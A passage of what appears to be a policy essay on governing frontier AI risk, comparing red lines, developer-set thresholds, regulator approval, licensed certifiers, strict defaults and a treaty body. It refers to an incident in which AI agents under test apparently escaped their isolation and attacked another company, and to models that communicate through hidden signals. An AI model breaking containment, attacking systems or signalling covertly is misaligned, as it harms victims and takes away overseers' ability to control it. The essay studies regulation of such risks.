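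Experts had discussed cyber red lines seven months earlier, at the Athens Roundtable session on unacceptable risks. According to The Future Society, they discussed banning models that can communicate through hidden signals and limiting access to sensitive data and infrastructure. They listed autonomous attacks as an unacceptable risk, but neither of those red lines prohibits an attack outright.

OpenAI's framework covered cyber attacks, but its thresholds required the least during testing, which is where the agents were. It required safeguards during development only for a Critical model, and OpenAI had not yet designated one. The framework also focused on harm far greater than any known from this incident.

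A floor would have helped here because a ban on the outcome applies wherever the system runs. OpenAI would have had a duty to contain its agents during tests, whatever level it had assigned to the model. That duty might not have prevented the break-in, since a company that already trusted its isolation would probably have run the same test. An outside verifier who inspected the isolation beforehand would have had a better chance of preventing it.

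No international body could have ruled on the case. Under the UN's cyber norms, states should not *knowingly* allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts, a standard that hardly fits an accident inside a private laboratory. In Europe, lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers models in testing. In California, OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. Under a hybrid design, the developer's home government would be the most natural judge, but it might be reluctant to punish a national champion for an attack on a foreign company. States would need to agree in advance that an independent verifier could see the logs and publish the facts.

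The verifier would also need a way to learn of an incident. If the developer has not noticed it, the first report may have to come from the victim.

Coglianese and Crum would impose stricter requirements after such an event. They compare AI to a dog on a leash, and think a dog with a history of aggression needs a stronger leash. This could mean more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or a rule that a regulator must approve the company's safety plan. A hybrid design could similarly take away some of a developer's freedom to set thresholds if its system breaches the floor.

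### Four possible repairs

The four repairs below each reduce developers' freedom. With all of them in place, developers would still run the tests and design the safeguards, but they would no longer set thresholds on their own.

If every developer had to use the same risk model, two honest companies would be less likely to reach different limits. In the invented example, an official figure of ten attempted attacks a year would have cut the second developer's permitted success rate from 0.6% to 0.2%. But all developers would also share the model's mistakes. Schuett and colleagues advise against highly specific rules for poorly understood risks, and a complete official model of how AI leads to catastrophe would be a very specific rule. Governments could begin by supplying only a few quantities, such as the number of likely attackers, and apply something like the banks' output floor to the rest.

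Prior approval of developers' thresholds would supply the half of Braithwaite's model that the combination lacks. The regulator would not need to approve every release. If five companies each set thresholds for four dangers, it would have 20 sets to review, and it would need to review a set again only when a company wanted to loosen it.

The strength of the combination depends heavily on what happens if the regulator is late. Under OpenAI's June framework, a federal agency would test models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that such a requirement would be only as strong as the agency's staffing. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment. A regulator that approves thresholds needs this power, because a company could otherwise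 release a model after the regulator had rejected its thresholds.

Governments could also license private bodies to do the approving. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that such bodies write standards and certify developers that choose to take part. Competition among them is supposed to keep the rules from becoming too complex and expensive. However, voluntary certification cannot guarantee a minimum standard across developers, because the least careful developer can opt out, and competition for customers can reward lenient certifiers.

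Participants at the Athens session discussed a tougher version in which governments would set the acceptable level of risk, licensed certifiers would develop the technical criteria, and a developer that failed to meet them could lose its licence to operate. This fits a hybrid design better because public authorities would still make the value judgement about acceptable risk. Developers would lose their role in writing the criteria, though they could still propose safeguards.

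States or a regulator could publish a cautious default threshold for each danger and let a developer depart from it only with good evidence. For biological attacks, the default might be the Berkeley researchers' figure of 25 percentage points of uplift at any stage. A developer whose model exceeded it could argue that attackers would still fail at the laboratory work, but could not release the model until the regulator agreed.

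A strict default is probably the most useful of the four, because it changes who suffers from delay and ignorance. If the regulator is short of staff, a model still goes on sale under OpenAI's framework, whereas a strict default stays in force and gives the developer a reason to produce better evidence or support a bigger budget for the regulator. Defaults also work before anyone has a reliable risk model. But they can be wrong, and one that blocks many harmless models would create pressure for exceptions. The regulator should publish each exception with its reasons, so that rivals and other governments can see whether exceptions have become routine.

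States could put the prohibitions in a treaty and the defaults in a technical annex that a standing body may change. The Montreal Protocol works partly this way, since its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying again. The leaders who signed the September call for global oversight of frontier AI asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call does not specify the thresholds.

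Such a body would have to act faster than most. Schuett and colleagues point out that even voluntary standards can take a long time to update when many parties must reach consensus. Unanimity would let any one government keep an obsolete threshold in place, while majority decisions could lead the United States or China to leave. As a compromise, the body could tighten a default immediately for a limited period, say six months, and governments would have to vote to make the change permanent. Developers would have to follow the new default in the meantime, and a government that objected would have to do so openly.
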